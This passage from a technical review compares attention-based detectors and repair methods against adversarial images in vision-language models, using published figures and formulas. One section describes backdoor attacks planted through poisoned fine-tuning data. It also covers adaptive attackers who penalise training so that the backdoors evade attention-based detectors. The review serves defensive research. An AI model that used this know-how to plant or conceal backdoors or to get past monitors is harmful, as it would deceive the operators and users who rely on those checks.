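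DHCP flattens this tensor and feeds it to a neural network with 128 hidden units, which outputs one score for "hallucinated" and one for "not hallucinated". For InstructBLIP, it uses two such networks and reports a hallucination only if both detect one. Unlike PIP, DHCP measures attention while the model answers the user's own question, so it needs no extra inference.

The main test follows POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a photograph. Zhang and colleagues generated 326,448 such questions about COCO photographs for training and 81,612 for testing. They then tested the same detectors on photographs from GQA, another collection. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that DHCP flags.

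| Model | Recall, COCO | False-alarm rate, COCO | Recall, GQA | False-alarm rate, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.7% | 1.9% | 64.9% | 10.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.9% | 2.7% | 56.1% | 11.7% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 89.0% | 5.7% | 73.3% | 15.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 78.4% | 7.2% | 83.3% | 24.3% |

Attention differs between right and wrong answers even on unaltered COCO images. The rise in false alarms on GQA resembles PIP's on ImageNet, which suggests that classifiers that use this attention are generally sensitive to where the photographs come from.

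Most of the mistakes here are missed objects, so "hallucination" is a slightly misleading label. On the official POPE questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised only 76.8% of the objects that were present, but it rarely reported absent ones. When Zhang and colleagues reversed every answer that DHCP flagged, the share of present objects recognised rose to 96.5%. DHCP therefore detects both missed objects and falsely reported ones.

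This attention also varies with the model's uncertainty. Among correct answers, those that DHCP wrongly flagged had an average gap of 0.487 between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", compared with 0.792 for those it didn't flag. Zhang and colleagues argue that many of these wrongly flagged answers are lucky guesses.

DHCP did much worse when another group ran it. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of only 60.7% on POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, although the recall and false-alarm rate in its table imply at least 83%. Too little training data may explain the lower score, since the official POPE set has only 9,000 questions. On Pascal VOC, another set of photographs, DHCP reached 92.2% with the same model.

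### Attention that shifts between layers or spreads out

Wen and colleagues' own detector uses the change in attention from one layer to the next. They average the attention weights over all heads, renormalise them over the visual tokens and compute the KL divergence of each layer's distribution from that of the layer below. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this gives 31 numbers for each object mentioned in a caption. A small network trained on these numbers alone reached an AUC of 85.7%. They also measured the object word's probability before and after masking the parts of the image with the most attention, which reached 72.8% alone. Combining the two signals reached 87.4%, so most of the useful information was already in the attention.

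Wen and colleagues measure attention from the query that predicts the object word, before that word joins the sequence. The word might cause the difference in the F3 measurements, but it can't here. Object words usually come in the middle of a caption, though, so this is evidence about attention to the image in general, not about the first response token.

Hallucinated answers may also come with more diffuse attention. Acharya, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, measured this in two medical models with the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. For $M$ weights sorted from smallest to largest, it is

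$$G=\frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{M} i\,a_i}{M\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_i}-\frac{M+1}{M},$$

which is zero when all weights are equal and approaches one when a single token gets everything.

Acharya and colleagues list the five heads per model whose attention to the image differed most clearly between hallucinated answers and the others. In eight of these ten heads, attention was more diffuse for hallucinated answers, but the differences were small. For example, the average coefficient in one MedGemma-4B head was 0.929 for hallucinated answers and 0.946 for the others. A classifier based on the image coefficients of all the heads they used reached AUCs between 67% and 89%, depending on the model and the dataset, and adding attention to the text improved these slightly. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) describes the same tendency outside medicine, with attention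 spread more evenly (higher entropy) for hallucinated words.

### Could PIP be detecting a model that misreads the image?

A successful attack makes the model misread the image, so PIP might be detecting the misreading rather than the attack. Two findings suggest this. Kim and colleagues found that their universal perturbation often blurred attention, and attention can also be diffuse in hallucinated answers. Zhang and colleagues found that InstructBLIP paid much more attention to the 8th visual token when it hallucinated on clean images. The same token stands out after an attack in F3, although the F3 paper is inconsistent about whether attention to it rises or falls.

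PIP's irrelevant probe question rules out part of this explanation. DHCP's labels depend on the question, because a model can be wrong about the colour of a shirt and right about everything else in the photograph. PIP's question is about a clock, so a mistake about the shirt can't affect the measured attention unless something in the visual tokens also affects how the model handles that question.

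PIP doesn't flag a photograph just because the model would get some question about it wrong. InstructBLIP answered 14% of the POPE questions about COCO photographs wrongly, but PIP flagged only 1% of clean COCO photographs. PIP's training would discourage such flags anyway, since the clean examples presumably include many photographs the model makes mistakes about.

The probe question doesn't rule out a more general failure to read the image. If an image is hard for the model to read whatever the question, the model should have trouble with the clock question too. PIP caught every image from attacks on the encoder's features, which damage the visual tokens regardless of the question. We would expect this result from a detector of unreadable images as well as from a detector of attacks.

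F3 is more vulnerable to this problem because it uses the user's own question. Some of the change in attention it reports could be the same change that DHCP finds when models make ordinary mistakes.

To separate the explanations, one could sort test images by whether they were attacked and whether the model answers correctly. The informative cases are attacked images that the model still answers correctly and clean images that it gets wrong. If PIP flags these attacked images but not the clean ones, it is detecting the perturbation. The opposite result would mean that it detects misreading. Zhang and colleagues could have answered part of this with PIP's test images, but they don't report which attacks succeeded.

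### Triggers planted in the model

Attention also changes when someone has tampered with the model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data. Each example pairs a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of the image, with an answer the attacker chose. The fine-tuned model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

A different group, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, found that visual tokens containing the trigger take attention away from the text, which they call "attention stealing". Their defence, CleanSight, compares the two totals in each head. For LLaVA-1.5-7B it uses three middle layers with 32 heads each, which gives 96 ratios:

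$$S_{\ell,h}=\frac{\text{attention to the visual tokens}}{\text{attention to the prompt's text}},\qquad d=\sqrt{\sum_{\ell,h}\left(\frac{S_{\ell,h}-\mu_{\ell,h}}{\sigma_{\ell,h}}\right)^2}.$$

The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from 200 clean images. CleanSight flags an image when $d$ exceeds the 99th percentile for those clean images. This rule relies on the total image weight, which F3's renormalised KL distance discards.

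When CleanSight flags an image, it removes the visual tokens that receive too much attention in any head. From the next layer on, it adds a large negative number to their scores, which brings their attention weights close to zero. The cutoff in the main experiments is a weight of only 0.0001. A head that spread just 6% of its attention evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens would put every token above this cutoff, so the pruning, though meant to be selective, may remove much of the image. The model can still answer, probably because earlier layers have already passed visual information to the question tokens. When Zhang and colleagues pruned every image without checking for a trigger, the VQA score on clean images was only 8.7 to 14.5 points lower than with the full method.

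In their tests without the defence, six kinds of backdoor in LLaVA-1.5-7B produced the attacker's phrase for at least 92% of triggered images across four datasets. The defence reduced this to at most 5%. Performance on clean images usually changed little, but one backdoored model's VQA score fell from 66.5 to 53.3 on one dataset.

Another experiment shows that the attention shift is part of how the backdoor works. Zhang and colleagues left the trigger in the image but forced the model to spread its attention evenly over the visual tokens, and the planted answer disappeared. Unlike this experiment, comparing attention charts for clean and adversarial images can't establish a cause.

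They also tested attackers who know about CleanSight and add a penalty during fine-tuning to hide the effect. The table shows how often the attack succeeded without and with the defence.

| What the attacker tries to hide | Patch | Faint overlaid picture | Invisible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| High image-to-text ratio | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% | 98.4% → 7.4% |
| Large distance $d$ | 88.4% → 0% | 98.8% → 0% | 52.7% → 4.2% |
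| Uneven attention over the image | 89.4% → 0% | 97.6% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor can't work without redirecting attention. The results are encouraging, but they cover only one setting for each penalty, and the paper doesn't report how strong the penalties were. An attacker could also try to hide several of these signs at once.

### Why a backdoor is a different problem

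We can infer little about PIP from CleanSight's success, because a backdoor attacker changes the model, while the attacker in the PIP experiments changes only the image. Fine-tuning trains the model to respond in one way to one kind of trigger, so attention shifts similarly for every image that contains it. A test-time attacker computes a new perturbation for each image, so the shift in attention can differ between images.

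The two kinds of attack also respond differently to changes in the image. In the SmoothShift experiments, shifting the image by three pixels undid much of the damage from adversarial perturbations. Blurring barely affected the backdoors on VQAv2, where the success rate stayed above 98%. A backdoored model has learned to recognise the trigger, so the precise pixel values matter much less.

The adaptive tests don't apply to PIP either, because an attacker on PIP has to fool a fixed detector with one image at a time. That may be much easier than planting a backdoor, which requires finding one set of model parameters that hides the effect on all triggered images and still produces normal answers on clean ones.

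PIP might still flag triggered images. The backdoors in these tests aim to produce the attacker's phrase whatever the user asks, so the trigger should also work with PIP's question about a clock. Flagging these images would be useful, but the operator would blame the image, reject it, and keep the compromised model.

A backdoored model can have unusual attention even without a trigger. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to inspect the model instead of the image. It runs 200 clean photographs through a suspect model and the official version of the same model. For each photograph, it computes how evenly the first layer of the language model spreads its attention over the image, using $1-\sum_m p_m^2$, averaged over heads and response tokens. It classifies the suspect as backdoored if these values distinguish the two models with an AUC of at least 80%.

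Any fine-tuning could change attention, so Ge and colleagues trained a harmless counterpart for each of their 96 backdoored models, using the same settings but clean data. EntropyScan flagged about 97% of the backdoored models and none of the harmless ones. The adaptive test is less convincing. As the attacker's penalty increased, the AUC fell from 90.6% to 81.3%, just above the threshold, while the backdoor still worked 70% of the time. Ge and colleagues consider this robust, but they didn't test stronger penalties, and a slightly stronger one might have let the backdoored models escape detection.

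The attention to clean images that PIP relies on can shift when the model changes. An SVM trained on the original model's attention may therefore raise more false alarms after the model is fine-tuned, so it would be sensible to measure the false-alarm rate again after every update.

### Noise, blur and compression

The most common changes to an image, such as compression, resizing and blur, are harmless. Neither PIP nor F3 reports the attention to clean images altered in these ways, and a search found no study that measures it alongside the attention to adversarial images. The closest is *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which tracks how the entropy of LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention changes as image quality declines. Entropy reflects how widely attention spreads but not which tokens receive it, and PIP's classifier depends on the attention to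 individual tokens.

Poor image quality probably has some effect on this attention. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that blur, noise and low light can make models answer wrongly without an attacker. In the four models with a vision encoder, restoring 12 to 23 well-chosen visual tokens could undo half of the recoverable damage.

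*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a different result for strong random noise. The noise affected nearly all of the entries in the vectors, and the damage did not come from any small part of the encoder's output. The two studies measure the damage differently, so they may not conflict. Either way, noise changes the visual tokens and therefore the attention keys.

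The effect probably depends on the model and the type of alteration. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) finds that an internal signal linked to hallucination also responds to zeroing half of the visual tokens. Blurring the image triggered the signal in one model but not in another whose image processing is less sensitive to blur.

Other evidence supports the opposite view. Random noise as small as an adversarial perturbation rarely changes a model's answer, and a visible square of random noise had little effect on OpenVLA's attention. The cause of PIP's false alarms on ImageNet is unknown, so they don't settle the question.

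### The missing control

PIP's SVM may have learned to recognise altered images in general, because its training included no harmless alterations. Checking this requires a test that includes clean images with added random noise of the same size as the attack, labelled as negatives.

The noise has to match the attack closely. If each value changes by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255, the typical (root-mean-square) change is about 4.6/255. An attack that pushes most values close to the limit changes the image more than that, and a classifier could tell the groups apart by size alone. A better control starts from the attack itself and randomly reverses the direction of each change:

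$$x_i^{\text{control}}=x_i+s_i\,(x_i^{\text{adv}}-x_i),\qquad s_i=\pm1\ \text{at random}.$$

Every pixel value then changes by exactly as much as in the attack, except for a few that would leave the valid range, but the changes are no longer coordinated. One should save all three versions of each photograph in the same format and check that the model still answers the control images correctly.

The test could begin with the existing SVM and threshold. If PIP flags only about 1% of the control images, as it does with untouched COCO photographs, it responds to the adversarial structure of the perturbation. If it flags most of them, it largely detects altered images, and its high recall is little evidence that it can distinguish attacks from other alterations.

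If the result lies in between, the next step is to retrain the SVM with control images included as negative examples. If recall stays close to the original 96.5% at the same false-alarm rate, attention does contain a signal specific to attacks, and the original training set failed to isolate it. A large drop would show how much of the published recall came from the alteration alone.

The negatives should also include images with everyday alterations. *RECAP* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, provides a usable range of settings. Its JPEG quality levels are 70, 30 and 10, from almost imperceptible to obvious, and its random noise has standard deviations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the weakest noise, about 13/255, is stronger than an attack at 8/255, so it can't replace the matched control. The set should also include resizing and mild blur. Each alteration should have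 its own false-alarm rate, because an average could hide a high rate for the alteration that a service's users produce most often.

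## Can the attention be used to repair an adversarial image?

If an attack shifts the model's attention, a defender could try to shift it back before the model answers. F3, a method by Zhang and colleagues, does this by altering the pixels of a suspect image so that the first-token attention moves towards a cleaner pattern. This kind of repair is called purification. F3 needs no training, but it has to compute gradients through the whole model for every image.

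### A step towards the clean attention

Zhang and colleagues began with a test that no real defender could run, because it requires the clean image. They attacked 1,000 VQAv2 photographs with C&W on InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B and compared the attention for each attacked image with the attention for its original. For any image $u$, the distance is

$$D(u)=\|A(u)-A(x)\|_2 ,$$

where $A(x)$ is the attention tensor of the clean image. They then changed the attacked image in one step:

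$$x^{p}=x^{\text{adv}}-\gamma\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla D(x^{\text{adv}})\bigr),\qquad \gamma\sim U[0,\gamma_\infty].$$

This is like a PGD step, except that it reduces the distance instead of increasing the model's loss. It lowers pixel values with a positive gradient and raises those with a negative one, each by the full amount allowed. For small changes, this reduces the distance as much as possible. For larger changes, the gradient is less reliable.

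With steps of up to 32/255, the VQA score rose from 24.88 to 45.89, compared with 75.95 for clean images. This recovered about 41% of the lost points, although the step targeted only the attention and did not use the correct answer.

### Random noise as a stand-in

In practice, the defender doesn't know the clean attention. F3 estimates it by adding random noise to the attacked image and measuring the attention again:

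$$x^{R}=x^{\text{adv}}-\alpha,\qquad \alpha\sim U[-\alpha_\infty,\alpha_\infty].$$

The noise may disrupt part of the attack, so $A(x^R)$ serves as the reference attention. F3 comes in three versions:

- **F3-v1** gives the noisy image $x^R$ to the model directly. The score stays near 25 with noise of up to 16/255 and reaches 31.34 at 32/255.
- **F3-v2** uses the step from the first test, but with the reference attention as its target. If $g$ is the gradient of $\|A(x^{\text{adv}})-A(x^R)\|_2$, the repaired image is $x^{\text{adv}}-\beta\operatorname{sign}(g)$, with $\beta$ drawn at random between 0 and $\beta_\infty$. The best score is 46.15, slightly higher than with the true clean attention.
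- **F3-v3** also sets the size of each change from the gradient, and its best score is 55.42.

The third version uses two formulas:

$$g_{\text{norm}}=\frac{g-g_{\min}}{g_{\max}-g_{\min}},\qquad x^{p}=x^{\text{adv}}-\beta_\infty\cdot\min\left(\frac{g_{\text{norm}}}{\operatorname{avg}(g_{\text{norm}})},\,1\right)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

Here $g_{\min}$ and $g_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest gradient entries in the image.

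Suppose the gradient entries run from −4 to 4 and average zero, so the average of $g_{\text{norm}}$ is 0.5. A pixel value of 120 has a gradient of −1, and the limit is 32/255. The normalised gradient is $(-1+4)/8=0.375$. Dividing this by the average of 0.5 gives 0.75, so the pixel value changes by $0.75\times 32=24$. Because the gradient is negative, the value rises from 120 to 144.

### Finer control or bigger steps?

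Zhang and colleagues designed the third version to make larger changes where the gradient is larger, but the formula as printed doesn't do this. In the example, a value with a gradient of −4 gets a normalised gradient of zero and doesn't move, although no other gradient is larger in magnitude. Every value with a positive gradient moves by the full 32, whether its gradient is 0.1 or 4.

If most gradients are small compared with the extremes, nearly every value will move by almost the full limit. The reported sizes of the changes support this. With a limit of 8/255, the paper reports a size of 7.64, which is about 96% of the limit if it is the average change per pixel value. If the code had used the gradients without their signs, the average change would be only about 70% of the limit for a bell-shaped spread of gradients.

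The second version takes a random step that averages half the limit, so the third version makes changes about twice as large at the same nominal setting. The table compares the methods by the average size of their changes, using reference noise of up to 16/255 for F3-v2 and F3-v3.

| Average change per value, about | Towards clean attention | F3-v2 | F3-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 27.85 | 28.56 | 28.02 |
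| 4/255 | 30.65 | 31.91 | 30.36 |
| 8/255 | 36.77 | 37.16 | 35.99 |
| 16/255 | 45.89 | 46.15 | 45.39 |
| 32/255 | not tested | not tested | 54.74 |

The scores in each row differ by less than two points. The third version seems to do better because it moves the pixels further, and there is no sign that finer control helps.

Apart from step size, following the gradient more closely helps. Zhang and colleagues split the repair into several smaller steps and recomputed the gradient each time. This raised the score from 35.99 to 45.74, with an average change of about 7.6/255.

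### Is the shifted attention the cause of the error?

Zhang and colleagues point to the link between attention and repair. For attacked images, the distance from clean attention is 16.03. F3-v3 reduces it to 7.82 and raises the score to 54.74. Weaker versions of F3 leave the attention further from clean attention and score lower.

This pattern would appear if the shifted attention caused the wrong answers, but also if F3 disrupted the attack and the visual tokens, hidden states and attention all moved back together. F3 changes pixels, so it can't alter the attention without altering everything else the model computes from the image.

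Several results in the paper suggest that the attention itself doesn't determine how well an image is repaired. With an average change of 16/255, the step towards the clean attention ended at a distance of 7.89 from it and F3-v2 at 9.16, but their scores were almost the same. F3-v3 with its largest step ended at 7.82, about as close as the step towards the clean attention, but scored almost nine points higher.

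These comparisons use tables that give different distances for the attacked images, 10.31 in the clean-attention test and 16.03 elsewhere. The lower value is probably wrong. If it were right, steps of up to 2/255 towards the clean attention would have increased the distance to 12.34, although a gradient should work best for small steps. If the starting distance were 16.03, the distance would fall at every setting. But if the whole clean-attention table used a different scale, its distances couldn't be compared with the others.

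The reference attention gives evidence that doesn't depend on this table. With noise of up to 2/255, the reference was no closer to the clean attention than the attacked image's attention was (16.06 against 16.03). F3-v3 still scored 52.33 with that reference, only three points below its best. So the reference can't be useful mainly because it estimates the clean attention well.

A short calculation shows what a reference like this contributes. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the attention weights with respect to the pixel values. For small noise $\alpha$, $A(x^R)\approx A(x^{\text{adv}})-J\alpha$, and the gradient becomes

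$$g\approx\frac{J^{\top}J\alpha}{\|J\alpha\|_2}.$$

The clean image does not appear in this expression. $J^{\top}J$ amplifies the parts of the random noise that affect the attention most, and F3 then takes a large step in the resulting direction. If this is right, F3 works by moving the image in directions to which the model is sensitive, which could be enough to disrupt a finely tuned attack. This remains a hypothesis, because the approximation may already be rough at 2/255.

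The attention gradient gives better directions than chance. F3-v2 at its largest setting scored 46.15, while random noise with the same average change scored 31.34. But the gradient of another internal quantity might work just as well, and Zhang and colleagues don't test one. A control could keep the same noise, images and step size, with the step computed from the visual tokens or the hidden state of the last prompt token instead. If it also scored about 55, attention would have no special role in the repair. Zhang and colleagues also don't compare F3-v3 with random changes as large as its own.

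A more direct test would leave the pixels unchanged and run the model on the attacked image, replacing its attention weights with those from the clean image but keeping its own value vectors. If the model then gave the correct answer, the attention would be responsible for much of the error. The reverse test would run the model on the clean image with the attention weights from the attacked image.

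### How well F3 works on other models and attacks

F3 also has results for models other than InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B. The table gives VQA scores for F3-v3 in tests where the attacker ignored the defence. The last column gives the share of the points lost to the attack that F3 recovered. The LLaVA and Qwen tests used AutoAttack with a budget of 16/255.

| Model | Attack | Clean | Attacked | After F3 | Recovered |
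|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XL | C&W | 56.49 | 16.40 | 42.81 | 66% |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XXL | C&W | 57.96 | 13.33 | 43.95 | 69% |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | C&W | 73.11 | 19.12 | 53.69 | 64% |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL | C&W | 71.54 | 19.46 | 52.20 | 63% |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | C&W | 61.59 | 20.86 | 49.43 | 70% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AutoAttack | 76.19 | 17.19 | 54.92 | 64% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | AutoAttack | 77.37 | 17.54 | 55.55 | 64% |
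| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | AutoAttack | 80.47 | 22.66 | 47.58 | 43% |

F3 therefore works on patch-token models as well as Q-Former models. It recovers less on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the newest model in the test, but one model is too few to tell whether newer designs are harder to repair.

A more damaging attack can be easier to undo. On InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 cut the score to 15.66, while C&W cut it to 24.88, but F3 brought the score back to 60.80 for AutoAttack and only 54.74 for C&W. PGD images recovered to 64.28. Clean images score only 63.26 after F3, so the remaining loss for PGD comes from the repair rather than the attack.

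### The cost to clean images

If F3 processes every image, it also changes those that nobody attacked. With reference noise of up to 16/255, Zhang and colleagues measured these scores on InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B:

| Largest change by F3-v3 | Clean images | C&W images |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 75.95 | 24.88 |
| 8/255 | 68.10 | 35.99 |
| 16/255 | 66.27 | 45.39 |
| 32/255 | 63.26 | 54.74 |

At the strongest setting, F3 gains 29.86 points on attacked images and loses 12.69 on clean ones. If $\pi$ is the share of attacked images, repairing everything raises the average score only when

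$$29.86\,\pi>12.69\,(1-\pi),$$

which requires $\pi$ to be above about 30%. Weaker settings need an even higher share, because even the 8/255 setting costs clean images almost eight points. Few services would see that many attacks.

A detector could reduce this loss by sending only suspicious images to F3. PIP caught 97.8% of C&W images in its COCO test and flagged 1% of the clean ones. If F3's gains and losses on the flagged images matched its averages, the gains would outweigh the losses once about 0.4% of images were attacked. With PIP's 10% false-alarm rate on ImageNet, the share would be closer to 4%. Zhang and colleagues developed both methods but don't report testing them together.

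VALD, the detector based on altered copies of an image, is part of a defence that works this way. Kadvil and colleagues report 1.8 seconds per image for captioning without a defence and 1.9 seconds when the early detector runs. The second figure apparently includes the time taken to write the caption. SmoothVLM, a defence that processes every image, took 52.7 seconds.

F3 itself is much faster than that. It raised inference time to 3.71 times normal on one type of GPU and 4.33 times on another. It needs one pass for the reference attention, a forward and a backward pass for the gradient, and another pass to answer. The backward pass also takes extra memory because the model has to keep intermediate results from all its layers.

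### Comparison with DiffPure

DiffPure is a purification method that doesn't look at the multimodal model at all. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, explain how it works. It first mixes the attacked image with random noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\kappa_t}\,x^{\text{adv}}+\sqrt{1-\kappa_t}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

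The number $\kappa_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the time $t$ increases, so later images contain more noise. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, then removes the noise in small steps. Ideally, the noise hides the perturbation and the diffusion model doesn't restore it, while the main content of the image survives.

On InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, DiffPure scored 61.64 and F3 scored 52.52, but DiffPure took about 50 times the normal inference time. Zhang and colleagues don't name the attack in this comparison. They list the score without a defence as 28.88, but other tables give 24.88, so one of the two may be a typo.

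The ranking was different on ImageNet, where F3 reached 65.1% accuracy after a C&W attack and DiffPure reached 59.9%. DiffPure also lowered accuracy on clean images more, from 81.5% to 62.3%, compared with 72.8% for F3 at the same setting. Zhang and colleagues argue that DiffPure does worse on images unlike those its diffusion model was trained on. That can't explain this result if they used the diffusion model they name for ImageNet. The larger problem may be that DiffPure removes fine detail along with the noise.

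Fu and colleagues' results also suggest that DiffPure removes detail from images. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, it lowered the score on clean TextVQA images, where the model has to read text, from 37.1 to 20.9. The score on clean VQAv2 images fell less, from 74.5 to 67.3.

Their own method, DiffCAP, adds noise in small amounts and stops once adding more hardly changes the vision encoder's output, so each image gets only as much noise as seems necessary. On VQAv2 attacks with a budget of 4/255, DiffCAP scored 68.5 and DiffPure 66.0. In a captioning test, DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds per image and DiffPure 2.3. These times can't be compared directly with F3's, which were measured on a different model and GPU. But they suggest that diffusion methods can be fast enough to use, which weakens the case that F3 is the only practical option.

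### What the adaptive test shows

Zhang and colleagues also tested F3 against an attacker who knows about it. They used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, with a budget of 8/255. This version averages over several draws of F3's noise at each step.

| Defence under adaptive attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution | 26.56 | 27.81 |
| JPEG compression | 33.02 | 37.81 |
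| Random resizing and padding | 43.08 | 41.52 |
| F3-v3 | 60.23 | 62.60 |

F3 did far better than the three older methods. It also scored 50.94 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where Zhang and colleagues didn't test the others.

LLaVA-1.5-7B scores higher here than the 54.92 it reached when the attacker ignored F3, but the adaptive attack had a budget of 8/255, compared with 16/255 for the other. Measuring how much the attacker gains from knowing about F3 would require both kinds of attack at the same budget, and the paper doesn't report that for LLaVA.

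The attack was also short, with 20 steps and 10 random draws per step instead of the usual 100 steps and 20 draws. Since the test combines two attacks, that comes to at most 400 passes per image instead of 4,000. Zhang and colleagues shortened the attack to keep computing time manageable.

F3 is also awkward to attack with gradients. The sign function in its formula has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. F3 also computes a gradient itself, so an attacker who differentiates through the entire method needs second derivatives. An attack that handles these parts badly can fail even when a successful perturbation exists, so its failure is little evidence that F3 is secure.

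The usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defence but replaces it with a smoother function when computing gradients. Zhang and colleagues don't say how their attack computes gradients through F3, so their scores may overstate its robustness. A stronger test would use BPDA, more steps and more random draws, at several budgets.

### An outside test

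The most informative test of F3 by another group is Chen and colleagues' comparison of it with their own defence, SmoothShift. Before the model answers, SmoothShift smooths the image and then shifts, rotates or rescales it slightly. It picks the operations and their settings at random.

One of SmoothShift's smoothing methods replaces each pixel value with the average of nearby values that differ from it by less than a threshold. This reduces small variations but preserves strong edges. SmoothShift then applies a spatial change, which disturbs the attack's alignment with the patch grid. It needs no gradients and no extra pass through the model.

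The next table gives VQAv2 scores on clean images, then after an attack with a budget of 4/255. The attacker ignored the defences. Frequency compression is an older image-processing method that doesn't use the model. *AOM* is a method for CLIP models that Chen and colleagues also applied to multimodal models.

| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3.5-4B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.40 / 30.34 | 80.44 / 14.58 | 75.82 / 34.14 |
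| F3-v3 | 68.24 / 58.62 | 66.08 / 54.84 | 64.20 / 53.42 |
| Frequency compression | 74.60 / 64.92 | 78.30 / 69.90 | 73.63 / 63.02 |
| AOM | 75.70 / 67.14 | 76.94 / 71.58 | 75.28 / 56.88 |
| SmoothShift | 75.71 / 69.78 | 79.07 / 73.56 | 74.82 / 71.72 |

F3 repairs a large part of the damage on all three models, two of which its designers never tested. But frequency compression does better on both clean and attacked images, without using the model's attention. Of the twelve defences in the comparison that need no retraining, F3 ranked fifth on attacked VQAv2 images with each model.

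F3 does most harm when the model has to read text. On clean TextVQA images, it cut Qwen3.5-4B's score from 71.10 to 36.94, while SmoothShift left it at 66.88. After an attack with a budget of 4/255, the model scored 22.26 with F3 and 56.16 with SmoothShift. Reading letters depends on fine detail, and F3's best settings in the original experiments change pixel values by up to 32/255, eight times the budget of this attack.

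Chen and colleagues designed SmoothShift, so they had an interest in its success, but they state that they used the recommended settings for the other defences. With a budget of 16/255 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, they measured 17.30 without a defence and 50.34 with F3, close to the 17.19 and 54.92 that Zhang and colleagues report. This is only a rough check because the attacks and images differ, but a badly broken version of F3 would probably not have come so close.

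The scoring may still have favoured SmoothShift. Chen and colleagues kept each image's worst score from up to five rounds of attack, and SmoothShift used the same random settings in every round. If F3 drew new noise each time, it had more chances to fail through bad luck. That wouldn't explain the harm to clean images, which had no attack rounds.

AOM is the closest of these methods to the missing control. According to the overview *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), AOM adds noise to an attacked image and uses the noisy version as an anchor. It then searches for a path from the attacked image to a cleaner one, guided by the vector that CLIP computes for the image. F3 also starts from a noisy copy but is guided by attention.

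AOM did better than F3 on all three models at 4/255, so attention isn't necessary for a good repair. But at 16/255 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, AOM scored 21.68 and F3 scored 50.34. The two methods differ in more than what guides the repair, so neither result isolates the effect of attention. TTC, which uses CLIP to add a counterattack to the image, did worse than F3 on all three models at 4/255.

SmoothShift's advantage also shrinks when the attacker knows about the defence. Chen and colleagues attacked it on TextVQA with a form of BPDA, averaging over random settings. Its accuracy fell, and generally kept falling as they averaged over more settings, but stayed above the score without a defence. F3's adaptive test averaged over only 10 draws, so averaging over more might lower its score too.

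Another recent defence, SIGN, changes far fewer pixels. It comes from *Structure-Guided Visual Perturbation Neutralization for LVLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a group unrelated to F3. SIGN maps which patch positions produce the strongest responses in the vision encoder across ordinary images, and combines this map with a check for pixels that stand out from their neighbours. It then replaces the highest-scoring 0.5% of pixels with an average of nearby ones.

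SIGN stopped more than 87% of attacks on average across six versions of InstructBLIP, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. It added about 0.16 seconds per image and changed the average success rate on clean images by at most half a percentage point. But these attacks were meant to produce harmful text, endless output or a particular wrong label, and a defense counted as successful if that output didn't appear, even if the model gave a different wrong answer. The 87% figure therefore can't be compared with F3's VQA scores. SIGN also hasn't been thoroughly tested against attackers who adapt to it.

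## Is the first token enough?

PIP and F3 both measure attention at a single step of the response, even when the response is dozens or hundreds of tokens long. An attack that takes effect later in the response could leave attention at that step almost unchanged.

### Reasons to start there

The model picks its first token from the prompt alone. At later steps, attention can differ between two images simply because the responses have diverged. The first step avoids this, provided the measurement uses the query of the last prompt token.

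The first token can also be the whole answer, such as "yes" or "no" to PIP's clock question. Every response has a first token, so a classifier gets the same kind of input however long the response is.

A check at the first token can also finish before the user sees any of the reply, which is useful because many services show words as the model generates them. In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on the first token's logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token, to recognise unanswerable questions, jailbreaks and deceptive questions in seven multimodal models. In a demonstration, when the classifier flagged a jailbreak, they replaced the start of the reply with a refusal and let the model continue from there.

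The first words of these replies were often as uninformative as "The", but their logits still separated the groups well. Logits of later tokens were less useful. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the model becomes more confident in its own text as it writes. But CLIP also did well on these tasks without a language model, which they take as a sign that the test sets are biased. Some of the first token's success may therefore come from easy tests. Logits are also a different signal from attention.

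### Repairing a whole caption from one token

The only test of F3 on longer responses uses captions of COCO photographs, with an attacker who knows about the defence. Zhang and colleagues still use only the first token's attention to guide the repair, and they don't name the model.

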